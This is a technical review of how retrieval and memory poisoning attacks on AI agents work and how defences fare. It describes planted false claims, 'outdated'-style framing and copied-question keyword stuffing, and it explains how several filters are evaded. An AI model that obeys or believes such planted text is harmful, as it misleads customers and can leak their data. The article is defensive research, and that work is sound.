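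But such a list doesn't show whether a document is true. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, the filter withheld its passages too. Accuracy didn't fall, because the system had generated short descriptions of the subjects in the documents, without recording where each came from. These descriptions carried the amendment's wording to the model in 14 of the 16 cases that He could measure. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. A company should therefore check documents before indexing them, since summaries and other derived text can carry a false claim past a later filter.

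Provenance checks also fail when the attacker is an authorized author or has stolen an author's account. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a provenance check worked no better than no defence against an insider with valid credentials. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to important pages would make such attacks harder.

Checks add to index lag. Xu and colleagues' system makes new text searchable at once but hides it if the checks haven't finished by a deadline. When the checking program had a backlog, the deadline reduced the median number of planted results from 34 to 7. Holding text back until the checks finished prevented this exposure, but legitimate text then took up to 6.3 seconds to appear. For a handbook, a six-second delay is acceptable, and so is a day's delay for a manager to read the change. Neither method helps if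 the check wrongly approves the reseller's message, which then stays searchable.

### Keeping trusted and untrusted text apart

No employee can verify every message sent to support, and the agent has to read those messages to answer them. Some systems therefore index everything but give trusted sources a higher score. The memory system that Karunanidhi tested, which is also the author's own product, used this formula, leaving out some smaller terms:

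score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

Trust had a weight of 0.15 in the score, and similarity to the question had a weight of 0.60. Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text, so a trusted text gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. An outside text could offset this by being 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false statements were worded like the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the genuine statements were, so the trust bonus had no measurable effect. Accuracy was 31.7% with the bonus and 30.0% without it.

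Karunanidhi then raised the weight for trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight for similarity to 0.45, so an outside text had to score 0.54 higher on similarity than a trusted one to outrank it. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But the new weights shut out nearly all outside text, poisoned or not. With no attack, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources.

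Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many results may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. Separate indexes make the limit simple to apply. The agent could take 15 chunks from the handbook index and 5 from the mail index, so the reseller couldn't displace the handbook by sending more messages. For a question about policy, the agent could search only the handbook. The limit doesn't stop the reader from accepting a false claim in the five mail chunks, so it works best when each chunk is also labelled with its source.

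### A filter based on agreement

Other defences compare the retrieved documents and remove any that disagree with the majority. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, do this with a second model, separate from the reader. They use the numbers inside that model rather than any text it writes. With ten retrieved documents, the filter works as follows:

1. The second model processes the question alone, then the question with each document in turn. The change in its internal numbers represents that document's effect.
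2. The filter keeps the numbers that respond most, shortens unusually large changes, and subtracts the average change across all ten documents. That average mostly reflects their shared subject, so the remainder should reflect how the documents differ.
3. It finds the geometric median of the ten results, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Outliers affect a median less than an average. For example, four values of 14 and one of 90 have an average of 29.2 but a median of 14.
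4. It scores each document by its distance from the others and passes on the closest ones, five at most.

The score combines two distances, both based on cosine similarity:

distance = (1 − λ) × distance from the median + λ × average distance from the four nearest documents

The weight λ changes with each question, so that the measure that separates the documents more clearly counts for more.

Quan and colleagues tested the filter with one planted text among ten, using three reader models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across three kinds of attack and three sets of questions, the filter reduced the attacks' success rate from 24–65% of questions to 3–11%. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 0 to 15 points, probably because it always discards at least half of the documents.

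They also prove that the filter removes every planted text under certain conditions. Planted texts must make up less than half of the results, the honest documents must have similar effects, and the planted texts must have clearly different ones. These conditions are stricter than they sound. Let p be the number of planted texts among the ten, E the largest distance between two honest documents after step 2, and D the distance between the average honest and average planted document. After the filter subtracts the overall average, the honest average lies pD/10 from zero. The theorem requires this to be more than 10E/(10 − 2p), so:

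D > 100E / (p × (10 − 2p))

With one planted text, D must be more than 12.5 times E. Real documents are rarely that much alike, so the guarantee probably covers few real searches. A company also can't check the condition for a particular question, because it would have to know which texts were planted. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

The filter got worse as the number of planted texts grew. With two planted texts among the ten, attacks succeeded on less than 14% of questions. With four or more, attacks succeeded more often than the reader answered correctly. Attackers who knew the method but had no access to the second model gained little. Quan and colleagues leave open what happens if the attacker can query that model. This is a realistic concern because their default model is public.

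Agreement among documents is also unreliable just after a policy changes. If a search returns the FAQ, the 2024 email, the old minutes and the corrected handbook page, a consensus filter could remove the handbook page because it is the only one that gives the figure as 14.

### Shortcuts in the tests

A defence can do well in tests by detecting a quirk of the planted texts rather than their false claims. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) combine three filters in *TRIS* and report what each contributes. The cluster filter embeds 50 candidates with a different model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. The copied-question filter removes texts that begin with nearly the same words as the question. The knowledge filter removes texts that contradict the answer a language model gives without any documents, unless they appear to describe a legitimate update. The table gives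 the results for the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions.

| Filters | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Cluster | 33% |
| Copied question | 4% |
| Knowledge | 68% |
| Cluster and copied question | 3% |
| All three | 9% |

The copied-question filter provides most of the protection, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried this, nearly all the planted texts still reached the top 50, and the filter caught almost none of them. The attack succeeded on 45% of questions without a defence and 32% with the cluster and copied-question filters. The knowledge filter lowered this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. It relies on what the model learned in training, so it would do little to protect answers about a company's refund policy. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it kept every document.

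This weakness affects much of the research. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences, including the one for TRIS. At least eight used planted texts that contained the question, and five used texts with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's original texts and changed nothing else, searches still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. A simple check for the copied question had caught all the original texts, so catching them did not show that a filter could recognize false claims.

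Kumar and Sahaym also found that a filter can rank planted documents as more suspicious than honest ones and still fail to remove them. A filter usually gives each document a suspicion score and removes those above a threshold. If honest documents score 0.05, planted ones score 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5, the ranking is perfect but the filter removes nothing.

Something close to this happened when they padded planted medical texts to a normal length with shuffled words. Their own detector still scored a planted text higher than a clean one about 95% of the time, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted texts. With a threshold that removed 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32%. A company could set such a threshold using only clean documents, but it would remove an average of one chunk from a list of 20 clean ones. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how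 many clean documents the defence removed at the threshold it used, so readers can't judge this loss.

The study was small, with 40 test questions for each of four collections, and most of the defences were the researchers' own versions of published methods. TrustRAG, tested with its original code, looks for groups of similar texts and didn't depend on the copied question. When it received all five planted texts and five honest ones, it removed 99.6% of planted texts that included the question and 98.0% of those that didn't. It also removed 12% of the honest texts. An attacker who plants only one text per question avoids creating a group of similar texts.

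In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) look for signs that an attacker has adjusted a text to suit the embedding model. They make small random changes to the passage or the model and measure how steadily the similarity score responds. They then lower the rank of passages with unstable responses, because an adjusted text may owe its high score to a few fragile features. Yin and colleagues don't claim that every planted text is unstable, and an ordinary email with a false refund period might well be as stable as the handbook page.

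### Recent documents and forged dates

Preferring recent documents has the opposite weakness to a consensus filter. Re-ranking by date reduced outdated results in Murshed's tests, but it would also rank the reseller's new message above the handbook page.

An attacker can also write a false date or cite a recent source that doesn't exist. In *KEPo* (2026), a language model invents such sources to make a false claim look like a scientific update. Official-looking updates are persuasive even when the reader also has the correct value. In the tests on building regulations, all 18 answers about invented amendments repeated the amendments, yet the scoring counted many of those answers as correct.

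A company can ignore dates in the text and use the time its own mail server received the message, which an outsider can't easily forge. This doesn't stop the reseller, whose message really is newer than the handbook page. Waiting for the message to age isn't reliable either. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested agents that remember images as well as text. In one memory system, the attack succeeded 75% of the time after six further turns of conversation, more often than immediately after the attacker planted the memory.

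Comparing dates only among the sources allowed to change a policy is safer. The same rule stops a forwarded email from restoring the old refund period. *ContextNest* (2026) does something similar by selecting only documents with the status "published", which excludes archived versions and drafts. The drawback is that the agent can be late to apply real policy changes. If a manager announces a new refund period by email before anyone edits the handbook, the agent keeps giving customers the old one.

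### How the reader handles conflicting documents

Some planted texts will get past the filters, so the way the system compares its sources matters. *Architecture Matters* tested four designs on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted document for each. A normal search returned at least one passage with the correct answer for every question. All four systems used the same small model, GPT-5-mini:

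- The plain pipeline passed ten passages to the model once.
- The agent could reword its search, search again and open individual documents.
- In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and discussed their answers, then another copy wrote the final answer.
- The code-based system received every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, usually about 2,600, and the model wrote code to search and compare them.

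The attack columns include only questions the system answered correctly without an attack. CorruptRAG calls the true answer outdated, while the ordinary false passage gives a wrong answer without doing so. The results for the ordinary passage cover only cases where the search retrieved it.

| System | Correct without an attack | CorruptRAG success | Ordinary false passage success |
|---|---|---|---|
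| Plain pipeline | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Code-based system | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Letting the model search again reduced both kinds of error, and the typical time per question rose only from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. But the agent was still vulnerable to the claim that other sources were outdated. When CorruptRAG misled the agent, 63% of the wrong answers repeated phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34% for the plain pipeline.

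The code-based system resisted CorruptRAG best, but it took 79.5 seconds. It also had far more legitimate text to compare with the planted document, so the experiment can't show how much the code itself helped. A company may not have that advantage, because if only one handbook page gives the current refund period, reading 2,600 other passages won't add evidence for it. Results could also differ with a larger model.

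The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack, though this may be partly because the study's version differed from the original design. The tests on building regulations found a similar problem with a defence that checked each answer against the passages it cited. Every configuration with this check refused to answer 69 to 80% of questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by as much as 74 points. A defence with an attack success rate near zero is therefore useful only if the system still answers ordinary questions.

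### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can also design the software so that retrieved text supplies information but doesn't choose the agent's actions. Karunanidhi describes one such design, CaMeL, which separates a program's steps from the data it processes. For a refund request, the steps might be to look up the order, look up the refund period and reply. A planted instruction to send order records to the reseller can't add a step.

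This separation doesn't protect against a false fact, because an agent that accepts the 90-day claim still follows the right steps. The company can prevent that by having the refund tool read the refund period from a setting that only authorized employees can change. It can also require an employee to approve unusual refunds.

Restricting what an agent can access limits the damage when other defences fail. An agent that answers a customer's email needs to see that customer's orders, but rarely anyone else's. Blocking images and links to outside sites would have closed the kind of route EchoLeak used to send data out.

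### Tracing and removing a planted document

Once an employee notices a wrong answer, the company has to find the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which takes the question and the wrong answer, retrieves the most relevant texts, and uses a language model to identify those responsible. It repeats the search until it finds no more of them among the top results. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) scores how responsible each candidate text is and adjusts the threshold to the case. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the responsible phrase within a document, which would help if an attacker had changed one sentence of a long, genuine page.

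*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting the attack before the reader answers. The method finds the words in each retrieved text that most influence the reader, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several texts. In a balanced setting, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks, with false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. On 17 questions for which at least three unpoisoned documents supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%, because their agreement can look like a coordinated attack. The method would probably miss a single planted document, since its claim wouldn't recur in other texts.

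Tracing is much easier if the company logs which chunks the reader received for each answer. Xu and colleagues also store each entry's document, source, version and the batch in which it arrived. The company can then use the evidence to decide how much to remove. It can remove a single false message or, if an attacker has taken over an employee's account, everything that came from the account during the takeover, including some legitimate text.

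The search should stop returning the entries immediately, even if deleting them from storage takes longer. Xu and colleagues warn that old backups can still contain them, so the company has to keep a list of removed entries and apply it whenever it restores or rebuilds the index. It also has to remove anything derived from the planted text, such as summaries and the agent's own notes. If the reseller's message is still in the mailbox, the indexing program will add it again during a rebuild. The company can use the log to identify and contact customers who received the wrong refund period.

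## Whether keyword search is harder to poison

A company worried about planted text could replace its agent's vector index with keyword search. Supporters argue that attacks written for an embedding model fail against word matching, that employees can see why a keyword search returned a text, and that there are no embeddings to steal or alter. Each argument is partly right, but switching to keyword search would not stop the reseller, whose message contains the same words customers use when they ask about returns.

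### Texts tuned to an embedding model

The first argument has good evidence for one kind of attack. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the words of 50 short passages until their embeddings were close to those of as many questions as possible. They added the passages to 2.6 million Wikipedia passages and tried new questions. At least one planted passage reached the top 20 for 99.4% of the questions with the embedding model they had targeted, and for none of them with BM25.

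They also tried to write passages that would rank high in BM25 for many questions at once. The resulting passages, such as one common word repeated 50 times, again had a 0% success rate. Repeated words and very common words add little to a BM25 score, so a short text can't match thousands of unrelated questions. The Black-Hole Attack also has no direct equivalent in a word index, which has no central point close to everything.

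Part of this protection comes from using a search method the attacker didn't expect, rather than from word matching itself. When Zhong and colleagues tried their passages on a closely related embedding model, the success rate was below 0.5%, and on unrelated models it was zero. Newer attacks carry over better to other models. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tuned planted texts to one embedding model, and the texts reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions with that model and 64.7% on average with five others.

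### What adding BM25 prevented

*Semantic Chameleon* tested whether hybrid retrieval gives similar protection. Each attack used two documents, one that looked harmless and one that contained the malicious advice, both worded to suit the embedding model. The collection contained 67,941 posts from a security forum. With embeddings alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With hybrid retrieval, no attack got both documents into the top five, even when BM25 supplied only 30% of the score. The documents were close to the question in meaning but lacked its exact words, so BM25 ranked them low.

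The attack was weak even against embeddings alone, where 3 of the 50 attacks (6%) fully succeeded. In the paper, full success also requires that the poisoned documents stay out of the results for most harmless questions, a condition called stealth.

An attacker who expects hybrid retrieval can choose words that suit both keyword and vector search. In 25 trials at each of three settings, this attack succeeded while meeting a stealth requirement 20 to 44% of the time. The paper compares those rates with the earlier 38%, which was measured without requiring stealth. Without that requirement, the new attack succeeded in every trial. The trials used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so having fewer competing posts may explain some of the increase over 38%.

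The 44% came from the setting that gave BM25 the most weight. Both planted documents were always retrieved for the targeted questions, so the settings differed only in how often the documents also appeared for other questions. They appeared less often when the search relied more on exact words, which made them harder to notice.

Hybrid retrieval didn't keep planted texts out of the results on Wikipedia. In 25 trials on a sample of 2,000 articles, both planted documents reached the top five every time, with or without BM25. These trials count as failed attacks in the paper because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless questions. But the reader would still have received the documents, and an attacker like the reseller may not care about stealth.

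Hybrid retrieval may help little when the planted text is on the right subject, as Qian's attack shows. The attack takes a genuine passage that already ranks first for the question, changes some words and adds a sentence with the false claim. Adding BM25 reduced the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten from 84.6% to 79.2%, and the share of false answers from 57.5% to 52.3%. The original passage probably shares many words with the question, so it ranks high in both keyword and vector search.

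Attackers also have little reason to tune a text to an embedding model. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), simple methods often did as well as complicated ones. Copying the question into the text may be enough, as with PoisonedRAG.

### Repeating the question's words

Copying the question into a message also raises its BM25 score. The reseller's message can include every word of "How long do customers have to return a product?", while a handbook page about refunds may contain only a few of them. BM25 also gives a matching word more weight in a shorter document. In a message a tenth of the average length, one occurrence of a word has a multiplier of 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 0.325), or about 1.58, compared with 1 in a document of average length.

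Sung, Zhou and colleagues measured this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), using two small collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). For each query, they planted five texts that contained the query followed by unrelated instructions. The table shows how often at least one of these texts reached the top ten.

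| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 100% | 91.0% |
| Embeddings (BGE-small) | 100% | 98.8% |

BM25 did slightly better on one collection and no better on the other. The hybrid method combined BM25 with an older way of deriving embeddings from word statistics, so a modern hybrid might give different results. Against the hybrid they tested, one planted text was nearly as effective as five, reaching the top ten for 100% and 88.9% of queries. Sung and colleagues didn't test whether a reader would believe the texts or follow the instructions.

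The attacker doesn't need to know the query's exact wording. For 162 long SciFact queries, Sung and colleagues gave the planted texts only two of the query's meaningful words, chosen at random. At least one planted text reached the top ten hybrid search results for 39.5% of these queries, and with four words that rose to 89.5%. Someone who wants to mislead customers about refunds could easily guess four words from a typical question.

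Website owners used the same trick, called keyword stuffing, against early search engines. It can also work against embedding models. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) put a query three times at the start of unrelated passages. With five embedding models, the altered passage reached the top five in 34 to 47% of cases.

### The same attack against both kinds of search

Rankings don't show how many users would get a false answer. Yang and colleagues measured the answers from both kinds of search, using the planted texts they had written to get past a re-ranker. Each question had five planted texts, and the re-ranker was always on.

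| Questions | Attack success, embedding search | Attack success, BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.0% | 40.8% |
| MS MARCO | 40.6% | 35.0% |
| HotpotQA | 73.2% | 64.4% |

BM25 lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 22 points, which is useful, but at least a third of the questions still got the attacker's answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to BM25 not taking into account how coherent a text's meaning is. They don't report how many planted texts reached the reader through BM25, so their explanation is hard to check.

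A second comparison also slightly favours BM25. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of promotional attack that add text to product descriptions in a shopping search. The added text can make a description match the query less well, which can push it out of the results. On average, 77.0% of the altered descriptions stayed in the top ten with BM25 and 82.8% with embeddings. The gap was largest when the added text was a fixed block of instructions (50.5% with BM25 and 68.0% with embeddings), but for two of the seven attacks, more descriptions stayed in the top ten with BM25. The two searches were tested on mostly different queries, so an average gap of six points is weak evidence.

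Studies of false rewrites of genuine documents disagree on whether keyword search is harder to poison. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to put errors into documents while keeping their keywords. With BM25, the attack succeeded on no questions until 30% of the documents were false, when it succeeded on 1.1%. With embeddings, it succeeded on roughly 3 to 10%. The attack was weak against both, and the researchers warn that it may underestimate what a real attacker could do.

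Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, found a case where BM25 did worse than embedding models. They extracted facts from documents, reversed or swapped them, and had a language model write new documents that kept the original terms. The attacker didn't need to know any questions. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell by about 10% with BM25 and by 2 to 5% with three embedding models. On HotpotQA, it fell by nearly 21% with one embedding model and by 2 to 4% with BM25 and the others. The result depends on the collection and the embedding model as much as on the choice between keyword and vector search.

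Embeddings can sometimes filter out planted text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) added about 13 words to web search results that research agents read. Co-STORM, an agent that kept every result, cited the planted content every time it retrieved the altered page. OmniThink, which kept only the three chunks with the most similar embeddings, cited it 46 to 67% of the time. Such a filter is less likely to remove the reseller's message, because that message is about the right subject.

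### Agents that search with grep

Nobody seems to have published a poisoning test of agents that search prose with grep. Sen and colleagues compared grep with vector search, but the text they added was irrelevant rather than deliberately misleading. The effects of an attack therefore have to be inferred from how grep works.

A planted line can get into the results of a plain line search more easily than into BM25's, because it doesn't have to outrank anything. A search for lines with "refund" and "days" would print both the reseller's claim and the handbook's.

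It is harder for an attacker to keep the genuine text out of grep's output. Five planted texts can fill the top five results of a vector search, but they can't remove the handbook's line from what grep returns. The agent also sees the file name beside each line, so it can tell which line comes from the handbook and which from the support mailbox. If the harness cuts off long output, though, an attacker could push the handbook's line past the limit by sending hundreds of matching messages.

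An agent's search words are harder to predict than a customer's question, but a message containing common words for refunds would match many of the patterns an agent might try.

Grep can add a risk if the agent runs it through a general command line, because the agent may then also be able to delete files or send them elsewhere, and an attacker could plant instructions to do so. A search tool that only returns text doesn't give the agent those abilities. Developers can reduce the risk by allowing only read-only search commands and blocking network access.

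### Whether a match is easier to inspect

Keyword matches are easier to explain. A developer can print how much each word contributed to a BM25 score, and grep prints the matching line, while a cosine similarity doesn't break down into readable parts.

This shows why a text matched but not whether it is true. The reseller's message and the handbook page both match because they are about returning products. Sung and colleagues tried a filter that removed texts containing nearly all of a query's words, with rarer words counting more. It stopped every text that repeated the full query. But on NFCorpus without an attack, the filter halved a standard score for ranking quality, from 0.267 to 0.134, because good documents also contain the query's words. Texts with only four of the query's words still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries.

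People can't reliably spot a well-written planted text either. Qian asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 documents. They marked 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's texts as suspicious, but only 14.7% of Qian's own, compared with 7.3% of genuine ones. An employee can usually read the text of a suspicious chunk whether keyword or vector search found it.

Word matching also depends on clean text. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that PDF conversion errors made matching much less reliable. If the handbook is a badly converted PDF and the reseller's message is plain text, a keyword search might find only the message.

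### Which risks disappear without a vector index

BM25 also uses a separate index, which normally stores words in readable form, often with their positions. Someone who steals it may therefore reconstruct much of the text without embedding inversion. Like a vector index, it can also hold deleted text until a program updates it.

| Risk | Vector index | BM25 | Grep on live files |
|---|---|---|---|
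| Text tuned only to an embedding model | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Planted vectors | Yes | No | No |
| Text that repeats likely search words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted text displaces genuine text | Yes | Yes | If output is cut off |
| Text recovered from a stolen index | Yes | Yes | No index to steal |
| Deleted text left in the index | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reader believes a false statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
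| Reader follows a planted instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two risks come from the reader, so changing the search can't remove them. Memory poisoning doesn't need a vector index either, because the attacker only has to write something that the agent later retrieves (*Ring-0 by Default*, 2026). The attacks collected in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) include instructions in ordinary files and in plain-text memory files that an agent reads at the start of a new session.

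The choice of agent may matter more than the choice of search. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks through content such as planted files and tool descriptions succeeded between 1.2% and 59.5% of the time, depending on the agent, even among agents that were good at ordinary tasks. These tests didn't compare search methods, but the range in success rates is far wider than the gaps between BM25 and embeddings in Yang and colleagues' results.

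The choice of sources also matters. An agent that searches only the handbook won't retrieve the reseller's message, whether it uses grep or a vector index.

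## What semantic search finds that keyword search misses

A vector index can find a relevant passage that shares no distinctive words with the question. Common words such as "customer" and "product" don't help a keyword search much, because they match too many passages. In an example from Cursor, which sells a programming agent, a search for where the code handles authentication finds a file that doesn't contain the word "authentication". Keyword search would be enough if every relevant passage contained a distinctive word from the question.

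Matching by meaning helps a fixed pipeline more than it helps an agent, because the pipeline searches for the customer's own words, while an agent can try different words when a search fails.

### Six questions for the handbook

The table lists six invented questions and the result to expect from a first search with each method.

| Question | Handbook text | Keyword search | Semantic search |
|---|---|---|---|
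| Can I get my money back if I change my mind? | Unwanted items qualify for a refund | Misses it | Finds it |
| Who pays the postage? | The company covers shipping costs | Misses it | Finds it |
| ¿Quién paga el envío? | The company covers shipping costs | Misses it | Finds it if the model knows Spanish |
| What does clause 7.3.2 cover? | 7.3.2 Gift cards | Finds it | Unreliable |
| What can't customers return? | Customers may not return opened software | Finds it among pages on what they can return | The same |
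| How long do I have to send back a present? | Gift returns: 60 days | Misses it at first | Finds it |

Embeddings help most with questions like the first two, a paraphrase and a synonym. An embedding model trained on several languages can also match the Spanish question to the English page. An agent with only keyword search could translate the question first, but if the documents are in several languages, it has to know which languages to try.

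Keyword search is better for finding a clause number such as 7.3.2. Deng and colleagues found that embeddings represent numbers poorly, so a semantic search for 7.3.2 may score clauses 7.3.1 and 7.2.3 about as high as the right one. Some keyword indexes split the number into 7, 3 and 2, so grep is the safest choice.

Neither keyword search nor semantic search handles negation well. BM25 ignores word order and gives little weight to a word as common as "not". In Yadav's tests, the embeddings of contradictory statements were as similar as those of paraphrases. Both methods will probably return the right page along with several wrong ones, and the reader has to tell them apart.

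For the last question, an agent might grep for "present" and get lines about presenting a receipt. It could then try "gift", which finds the page. Semantic search saves the agent one attempt here.

### Guessing the missing words

A language model can suggest other words before the search begins. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) measured how much this helps with 301 queries on a large collection of web pages. For a query about "vicarious trauma", for example, the added terms include "compassion fatigue". The table shows the share of relevant documents that matched at least one search term chosen by Claude Opus 4.6.

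| Search terms | Relevant documents matched | Worst tenth of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Key terms from the query | 69.6% | 15.9% |
| With alternatives for each key term | 82.3% | 37.8% |
| With related terms as well | 85.0% | 45.4% |

About 30% of the relevant documents matched none of the query's key terms, and the model's suggestions recovered half of those. For the worst tenth of queries, more than half of the relevant documents still didn't match.

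More search terms also bring in more irrelevant text. The full set of terms matched an average of 3.8 million documents per query, but only about 228 were relevant. InfiniSearch therefore combines terms to narrow the matches, then sorts what remains with a small embedding model, which doesn't require a stored vector index.

Claude chose all these terms without seeing any search results. An agent may do better because it can learn the handbook's vocabulary from the first results, especially in a collection where a few people wrote most of the pages. But, as with the outdated refund text, the agent has little reason to try other words if the first search returns a plausible answer.

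A company can also add the missing words to the documents. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions that each required finding one particular scientific paper. Adding publication details and eight keywords to the start of each paper raised the agent's score with BM25 from 75.8% to 84.0%. With two embedding models, the gain was less than 2 points. For the handbook, an employee could put "postage" and "delivery charges" at the top of the shipping page.

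### Grep and vector search on conversation logs

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen and colleagues compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. They tested ten pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs its searches. When search results appeared directly in the model's input, grep led to more correct answers in all ten pairings. Its lead ranged from 1.7 percentage points (two questions) to 23.3.

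When the harness saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search beat grep in five of the ten comparisons. GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's Codex harness fell from 93.1% to 55.2% with grep, and from 75.9% to 67.2% with vector search. The search hadn't changed, so the agent must have had trouble using the file.

A second experiment makes the first result look less certain. Sen and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated conversation in the logs, ending with the complete logs used in the first experiment.

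| Test on complete logs | Pairings won by grep | Pairings won by vectors |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, results in the input | 10 | 0 |
| First experiment, results in a file | 5 | 5 |
| Second experiment, results in the input | 4 | 5 |

The first and third rows appear to use the same settings, though the second experiment has no grep result for Codex. Claude Haiku 4.5 with grep in Claude Code scored 55.2% in one experiment and 81.9% in the other, and Sen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Until someone does, grep's win in every comparison is weak evidence that it is better, even on these logs.

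The setup also favoured grep. Many questions asked for exact dates, counts or preferences stated in the conversation, and a program had extracted dated events from the logs into separate records, which both methods could search.

The researchers' own harness, used in five of the ten pairings, gave the agent 15 results from vector search before it began its own searches. The paper describes no exception for the agents restricted to grep, so those agents could have taken search words from passages that semantic search had found. Grep also won the other five pairings in the first experiment, so the initial vector search results can't fully explain why it won.

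Sen and colleagues expect embeddings to be more useful when the evidence rarely repeats the question's words. They don't claim that grep is better in general.

### Keyword tools on PDF documents

*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin et al., 2025) tested search over documents rather than conversations. It compared an agent that used command-line tools to search PDF files for words and patterns with a fixed pipeline that retrieved five chunks from a vector index. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

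| Measure | Agent's score as a share of the pipeline's |
|---|---|
| Answer agrees with the retrieved text | 94.5% |
| Retrieved text contains the needed evidence | 88.1% |
| Answer is correct | 91.5% |

These are averages over five collections. The title overstates the result, because the agent scored below the pipeline on every measure in every collection. For correct answers, it nearly matched the pipeline on technical documents about the Solana blockchain (99.97%) but did much worse on essays by the investor Paul Graham (79.9%). Technical documents tend to use one name for each thing, and questions about them are likely to use the same name. A handbook is written in a similar way, but customers don't word their questions like that.

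The agent did better than the pipeline on a sixth collection, the financial reports of public companies. The pipeline scored 24.2%, and the paper gives the agent's average as 30.4% in one place and 32.7% in another.

Several of the collections consist of a single paper, so the agent often didn't have to find the right file among thousands. The pipeline also searched only once, while the agent could search repeatedly, the same imbalance as in the *LENS* tests. The study shows that an agent with simple tools can come close to a basic vector pipeline on a few documents, but not what the agent would have gained from also having semantic search.

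### BrowseComp-Plus

A fairer comparison gives the same agent each kind of search in turn. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. A typical question describes a person or thing through several obscure clues, and the agent has to combine evidence from about six documents.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings |
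|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Every model tested did better with embeddings than with keyword search. GPT-5 made slightly more searches with keyword search, 23.2 per question instead of 21.7, but rewording its queries didn't make up for the weaker search. In a separate study, *AgentIR* (2026), another research agent scored 34.0% with BM25 and 48.7% with a general embedding model.

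Chen and colleagues also searched with each full question as the query. The top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents with embeddings and 1.2% with BM25. After they added web pages to make the collection nearly 100 times larger, the top five contained 11.6% with embeddings and 2.2% with BM25. Semantic search therefore kept most of its lead in a collection far larger than those in which Li and colleagues' command-line agent broke down.

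### Better settings for BM25

Later studies found that the BM25 in these tests was poorly configured. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built an agent that could page through up to 1,000 results and open the promising ones, whereas the original agents saw only the start of five documents per search. With GPT-5 and BM25, the new agent answered 74.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original BM25 agent and 73.0% for the one with embeddings. (The last two figures differ slightly from those in the table because Hsu and colleagues regraded all the answers.) With GPT-5.5, the new agent reached 83.1%.

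They also changed BM25's constants, including k₁, which controls how much repeated words count. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word multiply its rarity score by 1.74 at the software's default k₁ of 0.9, and by 7.43 at their setting of 25. The documents average more than 5,000 words, so one mention may be incidental, while ten suggest the document is about that subject. On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new constants raised accuracy from 64% to 82%.

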